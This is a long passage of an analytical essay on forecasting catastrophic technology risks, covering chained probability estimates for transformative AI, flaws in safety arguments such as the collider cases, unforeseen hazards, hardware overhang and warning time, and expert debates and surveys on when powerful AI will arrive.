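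For a forecaster, these cases fall between the two kinds of bottleneck. Finding the first weakness in an assumption takes an idea that nobody can schedule. After that, the forecaster can track a number, such as the exponent or the count of operations. Refinement may lower it, as happened with the qubit requirement for RSA, or it may stay where it is until somebody has another idea. One data point is not enough to tell which will happen, so there is reason to prepare replacements well before the number approaches a practical attack.

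### Discoveries that need experiments

Machines will probably speed up discovery in mathematics first. A failed attempt uses only computing time, software can check a formal proof within minutes or hours, and a model can train on the results. Yudkowsky describes the methods behind the Riemann proof as likely to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". But in most sciences, a definite test takes equipment, materials and time.

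Suppose, with invented figures, that a discovery would take twenty years at the present pace, ten of thinking and ten of experiments, with no overlap. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the total falls to eleven years. If it becomes infinitely fast, the total is still ten. To finish sooner, the thinkers must also reduce the number of experiments, by choosing them better or learning more from each result. If they needed only half as many, tenfold faster thinking would bring the total down to six years.

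The earlier cases suggest that the two shares vary a great deal. The idea that made the hydrogen bomb possible in 1951 came from calculation and argument, and did not have to wait for a laboratory result. Fission is a mixed case. Physicists had been producing it for more than four years without recognizing it, so someone who read their data better could have discovered it sooner with no new apparatus. In fusion power, researchers had to build and run the tokamak to learn that it held its heat so much better, because thinking about the earlier machines had not settled the question.

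Sciences with many unexplained results on file could therefore speed up quickly at first, as machines work through data that people have misread, and then slow down when that data runs out. Nobody knows how much of it any field has. The mathematical results of 2026 show that a machine can find a deep idea that able people had missed for generations, so it is no longer safe to assume that a missing idea will keep blocking a discovery because it has done so until now. We cannot use those results to estimate how fast a laboratory culture grows, how long a furnace takes to build, or how often nature does something nobody thought to ask about.

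Popper and MacIntyre are hardest to answer on that last possibility. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement for 167 years before anyone proved it. But Hahn and Strassmann were looking for radium when they found barium, and a forecaster in 1938 who listed the open questions of nuclear chemistry would not have listed the one they answered. For a hazard that depends on a laboratory surprise, a forecaster can estimate how often a field produces surprises and how many of those have mattered, but has to leave some probability for a route nobody has described.

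## How strong the risk argument is and how much warning to expect

After forecasting each link, the forecaster has to combine the forecasts into one probability for the harm. The chance that every link holds is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is a theorem, so any error comes from the numbers people put in or from other routes to the harm that they leave out.

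### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is a good case to practice on, because they published every factor.

| Step | Kind | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | Invention | 60% | 60% |
| Invent a way to learn faster than people do | Invention | 40% | 24% |
| Run for under $25 an hour per human equivalent | Mostly engineering | 16% | 3.8% |
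| Cheap, capable robots | Both | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | Mostly engineering | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | Outside event | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | Outside event | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | Outside event | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | Outside event | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depression | Outside event | 95% | 0.40% |

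The 16 percent estimate for running cost alone cuts the total by a factor of six. If it were 80 percent, the total would be 2 percent.

Yudkowsky calls underestimating a probability in this way the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each. After Trump cleared the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

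Yudkowsky finds three errors in estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps. Forecasters judge later steps by today's world instead of assuming that every earlier step has succeeded. They forget that a step might be reached in other ways. They also prefer middling probabilities, so splitting an event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. Ten steps at 70 percent each give a combined probability of about 3 percent, compared with about 60 percent if each step is at 95 percent.

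He also attacked the long chain of probabilities Jeff Kaufman used to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed the earlier steps, that he knew of no other route nearly as likely, and that he would like to see how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method constantly. That is only one person's memory, but nobody in the exchange produced a broader record of the method failing. It seems better to keep the chain and check it for the three errors.

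### Checking the chain

The first error can be very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harm needs five steps and that the field is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 percent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 10 percent chance. Before any step is attempted, each has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives 3 percent. But success at the first step is strong evidence that the field is easy, so the chances for the later steps, if all the earlier ones succeed, are 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent. The correct product is about 30 percent.

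Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and meant each of their probabilities to assume that the earlier steps had happened, but this is hard to do consistently. Their figure for war rests largely on Taiwan, which now makes most of the advanced chips. Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had massively scaled up chip production. When a critic pointed this out, they agreed that their odds might reflect today's conditions too closely. They had a better answer to the complaint that they overstated the threat from outside events. If the technology is barely on course to arrive by 2043, even a short delay makes it miss the deadline. That is consistent, but it also means that anyone who raises the first five probabilities should raise the last five too, because an earlier arrival leaves more time to absorb delays.

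Progress on several of the steps can also make up for a lack of progress on others. Better algorithms lower the running cost, and very cheap computing can compensate for clumsy algorithms. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of beating their average, all five do so only 3 percent of the time, but their sum beats its average half the time. Multiplying the chances that each quantity passes its own threshold therefore gives too low a probability when the outcome depends on their combined effect.

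The list of outside events also includes five that could cause delays and none that could speed up progress. Critics suggested three of the second kind: a race between governments, an expensive early AGI that supplies missing scientific ideas, and an investment boom. If each has a 5 percent chance of putting a late project back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Five percent is probably too high if most late projects are decades late, but even 1 percent each would bring the total to about 3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

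The two inventions look more likely in 2026 than they did in 2023. Machines have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations, and METR has found that research at one leading company is speeding up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected learning to be slow wherever a system must act in the physical world and wait for the result, as driverless cars do. The recent proofs needed no experiments, so they don't refute this, and the entry for robots has changed less.

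The running cost is harder to judge. Their analysis required efficiency to improve at least 100,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. If the cost of running a model on human-level work fell as fast, a 100,000-fold drop would take about ten and a half years. But training a model is different from running it, and a trend measured on existing tasks may not hold for tasks that no model can yet do.

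Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of each of the two inventions to 90 percent and the probability of a low enough running cost to 50 percent. The product of all the steps is then 4 percent. Raising robots and chips to 80 percent each makes it 10 percent, and raising the combined probability of avoiding derailment by outside events to 60 percent makes it 16 percent. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10 percent would take unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. High probabilities for the software steps are no longer unreasonable, but those for the physical steps still need an argument.

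### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who has corrected every entry has the probability of the harm only on the assumption that the whole argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the missing part. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a careful report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives a second term of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

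One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on journal records, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in roughly 1 or 2 percent of cases.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved a model error. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old had a flaw in its theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A second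 team might have caught the lithium error, but checking could not have caught Kelvin's before someone discovered radioactivity. A safety argument can therefore contain a flaw that nobody can find until a discovery is made.

Particle colliders provide the best-documented case. In 1999 physicists calculated that the chance of a collider at Brookhaven, New York, producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth was under 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The argument did have a gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, but people can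 observe only a planet that has survived. Their corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, discussing the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low number as an overall estimate. It can only describe the risk assuming that all the physics behind it is right.

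The remedy is a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that black holes made at the collider would be safe. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If both expectations failed, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments are fully independent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A second argument that rests on the same theory as the first lowers that chance much less.

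For AI, the formula is a reason against great confidence in either direction, because doubt about an argument pulls the estimate toward whatever a person would believe without it. If the structure of the 0.4 percent estimate has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the true chance would then be 20 percent, the overall figure is 4.3 percent. The ten steps contribute only 0.3 percentage points of that. The same applies to an argument for doom that gives 95 percent if it is sound. Someone who thinks it 60 percent likely to be sound, and who would otherwise put the probability of doom at 10 percent, should estimate 61 percent.

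The estimate therefore depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make the thing dangerous, so a forecaster needs some separate reason to think this probability is high, such as the record of similar ventures.

### Dangers that nobody has described

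Some arguments for risk don't lay out a chain of steps that readers can check. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. Before physicists understood fission, nobody could have known that these weapons would be hard to make.

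The urn illustrates well that a safe record may be luck, but it doesn't give a probability. After 10,000 harmless balls, Laplace's rule would give a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the next one is black, but nobody can say what counts as one ball. The record also has the same bias as the collider argument, since nobody would be left to count after a black ball. Someone must eventually draw a black ball if the chance per draw stays constant. At 1 in 10,000 per draw, the total chance reaches 63 percent after 10,000 draws. But if the risk were 1 percent in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2 percent. People can also inspect a technology while they are still developing it, and some inventions protect against others.

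In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century from unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30. He gave the same odds for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that escapes human control. He described such figures as rough, perhaps wrong by a factor of three either way, which gives a range of about 1 to 10 percent for unforeseen risks. The reasoning is that a forecaster in 1930 who listed every known threat would have missed the nuclear bomb, and today's list is probably incomplete too. That supports a figure above zero, but it doesn't much favor 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

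One objection is that any danger could be argued for this way. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so if an unproved possibility and very high stakes were enough to rule out an action, nobody could do anything. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no known mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop the pencil, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply is persuasive for pencils but works less well for new technology, where one outcome may be more likely than the other and nobody knows which. Halting research would also prevent the discovery of cures and defenses.

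Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, limit the argument differently. They demand near-certainty of safety only where harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, because the evidence would then arrive too late to use. They leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This limit rules out most frivolous uses of the argument but makes the remaining uses more extreme. They treat total ruin as infinitely bad, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every possible benefit, and the rule gives no answer when both acting and abstaining carry some chance of ruin. They would forbid genetically modified crops under this rule but not nuclear energy, a division many specialists would dispute. To sort the cases, they had to describe how the harm would spread, which is already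 part of a mechanism.

A third reply, specific to AI, comes from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The paper grants that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could seem to prohibit almost anything, but calls the objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. It adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also relied on expert judgment rather than large statistical trials. But a high claimed probability answers the objection only if something supports the claim, and those engineers could name the part they expected to fail.

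An argument that doesn't identify a mechanism can justify assigning some probability to a risk, but not banning a particular line of research, because it gives no reason to single out that line.

### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, May 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two more numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is *ignorance*.

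Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Someone who considered only the visible sides would estimate the probability at 1/3.

For a catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among evidence that it will happen, evidence that it will not, and ignorance. Two experts who both say "25 percent" can then mean very different things:

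| | For | Against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nearly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 25 percent in both rows, even though the second expert has almost no evidence of any kind. Lohn applies the idea to a study in which a concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 25 percent and a skeptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Mathematically, both groups could hold the same Belief of 0.0005 and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe and how much they think is unknown. The reasons the groups gave suggest otherwise, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it.

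The method has its own problems, several of which Lohn acknowledges. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and assign nothing to ignorance, one standard rule for combining their views gives a Plausibility of 4 percent and another gives 32, because the second rule counts disagreement as ignorance. The probability also depends on how ignorance is converted. If the nearly ignorant expert split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, their probability would be 50 percent instead of 25.

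Plausibility near 1 is also easy to get. A link that nobody has ruled out has high Plausibility and low Belief almost by definition, and so does Bostrom's black ball. A policymaker who acted on Plausibility alone would run into the pencil problem again. Belief and Plausibility are more useful for choosing research than for choosing policy, because together they show whether Belief is low because there is good evidence of safety or because nobody has looked. Lohn asks only that officials keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

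### Why a later date can bring less warning

A danger expected in thirty years leaves more time to prepare than one expected in ten only if people can see it coming. Suppose a hazard needs a new idea and a thousand times more computing power than anyone has, and that computing power doubles every year. The hardware will be ready in ten years. If someone has the idea in year two, the world gets eight years of warning, during which weak versions running on weak machines show the danger. If the idea arrives in year twenty, the hardware has been ready for a decade, and the first version can run with a thousand times the power it needs. The harm comes ten years later than in the first case, but the only warning is the time it takes to build that first version.

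*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) applied this reasoning to AI, in response to writers who expected human-level AI within decades of computers matching the brain's processing power. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, points out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. This suggested to them that ideas might be the scarce input. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and they can add copies only as fast as they can add machines. If ideas are the limit, hardware will pass the necessary level long before anyone knows how to use it, and the makers can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for the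 surplus computing power. Sandberg concludes that someone pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and suddenly, and that it is hard to argue coherently that it will arrive late and smoothly.

The stock of computing power can build up quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, though estimates for recent years are very uncertain. At that rate, a run at the limit of what the richest developer can manage today would need about one-ninetieth of the computation used in the largest run three years from now. The machines that companies bought for language models could also run most other designs. So if language models turn out to be a dead end, the money spent on them will still have shortened the warning for whatever replaces them.

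Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) also argues that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people building them. Szilard fits this pattern, since he gave up his chain-reaction patent in the same month as the discovery that vindicated it. The title refers to experiments in which smoke entered a room. Most people acted when they were alone, but far fewer did when others sat by calmly. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and Yudkowsky expects no event to make it socially safe to act on concerns about AI.

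A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI has had the opposite problem and has been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that how far away a missing idea feels is a poor guide to when it will come. The essay's pattern also reflects selection, since people don't tell stories about technologies that seemed decades away and were. But the case for short warning doesn't depend on the pattern, because if an idea has a constant arrival rate, the last year before its discovery looks like any earlier year.

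People can expect some warning of a risk that waits on engineering, because they can track the number of reliable qubits or the price of a component. They will get less warning than the trend suggests if the work is secret or if a better method suddenly lowers the engineering requirement, as happened with quantum attacks on RSA.

### Whether new ideas start weak

The main reason to expect more warning is that a new idea usually works badly at first. While its developers find errors, tune the design and learn where it fails, others can see it improving. Progress in AI has mostly come from growth in hardware, spending and algorithms together, and seldom from an idea that worked at full strength from the start. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and tokamaks still don't supply power to any grid.

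The hydrogen bomb is the counterexample, because it took less than 20 months once someone had the idea. Its builders already had everything else they needed, so the overhang argument would predict that speed. But these three cases were chosen for other reasons, so they prove little.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts the next step, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported. Shulman and Sandberg's own argument gives this doubt some support. They attribute slow software progress partly to the difficulty of dividing up research, and say that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. If so, 10,000 copies of a human-level AI would run into the same limit,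 and faster copies would still have to wait for experiments.

So an overhang guarantees that there will be many copies soon after the idea works, but not that they will improve quickly. Many copies could be dangerous without improving further if one of them could already do serious harm. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new design to need very little refinement before it is overwhelmingly capable. How much warning we get therefore depends on how much of the refinement needs slow real-world testing. Software that a computer can test may go from weak to strong in months, while a new material or organism will probably take years.

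### What each kind of risk justifies

When we know how a risk would arise, we can justify specific safeguards and use a forecast to decide when to start on them. Adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If records must stay secret for ten years and replacing their encryption takes seven, the replacement has to begin seventeen years before the first machine that can break the old encryption. Even an estimated 10 percent chance of such a machine within seventeen years is reason to begin now. The safeguard can also be narrow, because we know from the attack's design which kinds of encryption are at risk.

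When the mechanism is unknown, narrow safeguards are mostly wasted, and the money should go to measures that help against many hazards. Suppose there are ten hazards that nobody can describe, each with a 0.3 percent chance. A measure that halves the damage from all ten is worth about as much as one that halves the damage from a single known hazard with a 3 percent chance. Such broad measures include stocks of food and protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, backup communications, and encryption software that lets its operators change the algorithm quickly. That software helps whether a quantum computer or unpublished mathematics breaks the current algorithm.

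Risks that wait on a discovery also need different monitoring. Forecasters can track how much computing power is already available to exploit a new idea, how many people and machines are searching for one, and how quickly new results spread, even though they can't watch for an idea they can't describe. Growth in the available computing power is a reason to expect less warning time after a discovery, even when nothing suggests that the discovery is close.

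Some of the work has to come early because institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting now on rules against extreme concentrations of power, AI tools that help people make decisions, and wider understanding of what rapid progress would bring. They cite Robert Kennedy's reflection that if the government had had only twenty-four hours to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, it would probably have taken a much riskier course.

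Bostrom draws a far more drastic conclusion, that stabilizing a vulnerable world would require greatly expanded preventive policing and global governance. Those powers would themselves be dangerous. The urn argument is too weak to justify them, though a demonstrated black ball might.

Sandberg noted that few people will pay for years to maintain defenses against a late surprise that looks unlikely. Reserves that are also useful in ordinary floods, epidemics and network failures are easier to maintain. Developers and governments can also agree in advance on what to do if a small, cheap system suddenly matches a large one, since there may be no time to negotiate afterward. For example, they can decide who must be told and which experiments must stop until someone has checked the result.

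## Whether powerful AI still waits on a discovery

Powerful AI here means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Much of the argument over when it will arrive is about whether more engineering on today's methods will be enough or whether somebody must first make a discovery. Known physics permits such a system, since the human brain already does this work. Developers can also track quantities such as computing power and the length of task a model can finish, but able people still disagree because nobody has shown what value of either would be enough.

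### The case that refinement is enough

Few people now argue that powerful AI only requires making today's models larger. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the present recipe as training a large transformer to predict human-made data, adjusting it in several further stages, then letting it reason at length and use tools. They see "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe will not reach human-level general intelligence. Researchers are trying to add much longer working memory, the ability to keep learning after release, and reliable decision-making in settings that change as the system acts.

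Genewein and colleagues call these additions *evolutions* of the current paradigm, because large teams with access to the strongest models are already working on them. They reserve *paradigm shift* for larger changes, such as a completely new architecture. So someone can agree that the current paradigm falls short and still think that the rest is engineering. But nobody can be sure in advance which additions are evolutions. Learning after release might need only patient work, or it might require an understanding that researchers don't yet have, as stopping the gas from leaking did in early fusion machines.

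The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes a fuller case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski argues that each training method limits how capable a model can become, and that developers have already raised the limit twice by changing methods. A model that only predicts human text can at best match what people write in large quantities. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was also trained on people's judgments of answers, which raised the limit to the best answers people can recognize. Since September 2024, reasoning models have also been trained on problems a computer can grade, so the training no longer depends on people judging each answer. Because developers made these two changes within a few years, Demski expects companies to switch methods again when the current one stops producing gains.

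A listener objected that skeptics name a shortcoming, optimists name a fix, and there may be many more shortcomings that nobody has noticed. Demski replied that developers can try again after every failure, and that they don't have to fix everything as long as models become good enough at AI research to take over the fixing. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives about a 50 percent chance that by 2029 there will be general AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit.

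Demski admits that this estimate is unstable. Demski tends to put the median date for superintelligence decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and years away after talking with people who expect it soon. If one person can keep moving between the two views over several years, the public evidence probably does not settle which is right.

Genewein and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent, called AIXI, that does as well as possible on average across every task a computer could pose. No computer can run AIXI, but training a huge model to predict text can be seen as a crude approximation to AIXI's ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical barrier to taking today's methods beyond human level, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The absence of a known barrier supports only the grade "not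 ruled out", which is all that Drexler's supporters could claim for the molecular assembler.

Past progress is better evidence. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance mostly to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are the best-known people who think language models are the wrong route to general AI. According to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first general AI may still use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun's main argument is that text contains too little about how the physical world works, so a machine must learn to predict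 the results of its own actions and use those predictions to plan. Marcus argues that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that explicit symbols and rules would make them more reliable.

Both men could be right that the weakness exists but mistaken about how long it will last. Genewein and colleagues already list internal models of the world among their evolutions. Developers have also built a partial version of what Marcus wants, a language model that writes proofs for a separate program to check, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a repair counts as a new paradigm, which matters little to a forecaster who only needs a date.

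Benson-Tilsen's objection, made in a debate with Demski, is harder to answer. It holds that a strong mind needs many separate algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an immense search, and that people have few of them so far. People who expect general AI to arrive soon argue that because models keep succeeding at new tasks, they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies that step. A search engine can show a fine poem within seconds, which looks like a new ability to anyone who forgets that a person wrote the poem. Developers also train models on short, clear tasks with measurable results, and success is easiest to see on those same tasks.

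In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), posted under the name TsviBT, Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years at 3 to 10 percent. Pressed by a commenter, he later listed three things that would change his mind:

- an AI that on its own invents many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians
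- an AI that does insightful science on its own
- a model as good as those of the time that learned from 300 times less data

The proofs of 2026 are relevant to the first item but do not clearly meet it. They answered questions that people had already posed, and it will take years to see whether mathematicians adopt any concepts from them. In 2025, Demski reported that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically slip in a step that assumed the conclusion, and that newer models only made the error harder to find. Both debaters believed this at the time, but models now produce long original proofs that pass a mechanical check.

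There has been less progress on reducing the amount of data models need. Demski cites a research competition in which small transformers reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after learning from about as much language as a person hears. This shows that developers can train models on less data, but the models in the competition were far less capable than today's.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

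Steven Byrnes agrees with the skeptics that language models will never become powerful AI, but he is more alarmed about AI than almost any of them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. As proof that it exists, he points to the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, which has about 100 million broadly similar repeating units. Byrnes thinks it runs a single learning method that starts with almost nothing learned. People have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savanna. Language models cannot yet found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business with no human help, and Byrnes expects they never will.

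The rest of the scenario follows from how little computing power and research Byrnes thinks the new design would need. He guesses that someone could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Getting from a version that seems irrelevant to one that far outperforms people in almost every field might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built around language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build such a system, and governments that monitor giant data centers would miss most of them. Byrnes thinks such a system is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows.

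If this is right, there would be very little warning, because the overhang already exists. But the figures rest largely on Byrnes's own opinions about what the brain computes, and the existence proof alone does not support them. Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. That is little for a brain, but enough to hold a great many separate ideas. Benson-Tilsen considers the same brain and the same evolution and concludes that many ideas are missing, while Byrnes concludes that it may be only one. The number matters a great deal to the forecast, because several discoveries that must come in order are much less likely to arrive within a few years than a single one.

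Byrnes argues that the missing core could still be undiscovered, even though its value gives people a strong reason to look for it. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden leap that people could have made years earlier, but lists exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing core to the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, apparently just because it was hard.

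The comparison both supports and weakens Byrnes's argument. The proof of November 2026 shows that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved within weeks. But it is now harder to believe his prediction that language models would be no more than helpful research tools, like programming libraries, in the search for a new paradigm. His low estimate of the computing power needed also makes an automated search more promising, because a design that trains on one graphics card takes few resources to test.

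### A missing idea that comes soon

Alexander tells people who find comfort in the need for a new paradigm that finding one may not take long. Besides the Lindy calculation, he gives an argument about incentives in Astral Codex Ten. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the leading companies have little reason to bet on anything else. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and then progress will resume. Extending the current trend could therefore give about the right date for general intelligence even if language models never reach it.

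That depends on the right proposal already being available and usable. The hydrogen bomb fits Alexander's account, since scientists in both countries found a new design soon after abandoning the old one, but magnetic fusion doesn't, because physicists worked for more than a decade with machines that leaked plasma. AI companies can test a proposal much faster than physicists could build a reactor, which is a reason to lean toward Alexander's account, but a few months seems optimistic for a typical delay.

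The people who gave numbers were forecasting different events at different times, so the table shows only how far apart they are.

| | What is missing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demski (2025) | Refinements like those developers already make | About 50% by 2029 for AI that improves itself without limit |
| Alexander (2026) | Perhaps one advance as large as the transformer or deep learning | 25% for that advance within 3 to 5 years |
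| Byrnes (2025) | A simple core that language models lack | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Benson-Tilsen (2023) | Many algorithmic ideas | 3 to 10% for AGI within 10 to 15 years |

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

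Respondents were not asked about dates, so the figure does not prove that general AI is far away, though people often cite it as proof. They also were not told whether a method such as training on computer-graded problems counts as scaling or as something new. Reasoning models were about six months old when the survey came out, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 were still to come. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting the missing ingredient within two years. The consensus that Genewein and colleagues describe in 2026 suggests that opinion on the bare recipe has not reversed, though they report an impression rather than a count.

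The LEAP panel forecast a date for AGI in its April and May 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

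News reports tend to drop the condition. Multiplying the medians together is only approximate, but it gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and 50 percent only in the late 2050s. An older survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, done in 2023 and cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, found a 50 percent chance by 2047 of AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people. That survey used a stricter definition, so the two dates do not show which way opinion has moved. LEAP has better evidence of movement because it asked one question twice. Over nine months, experts raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by about 0.4.

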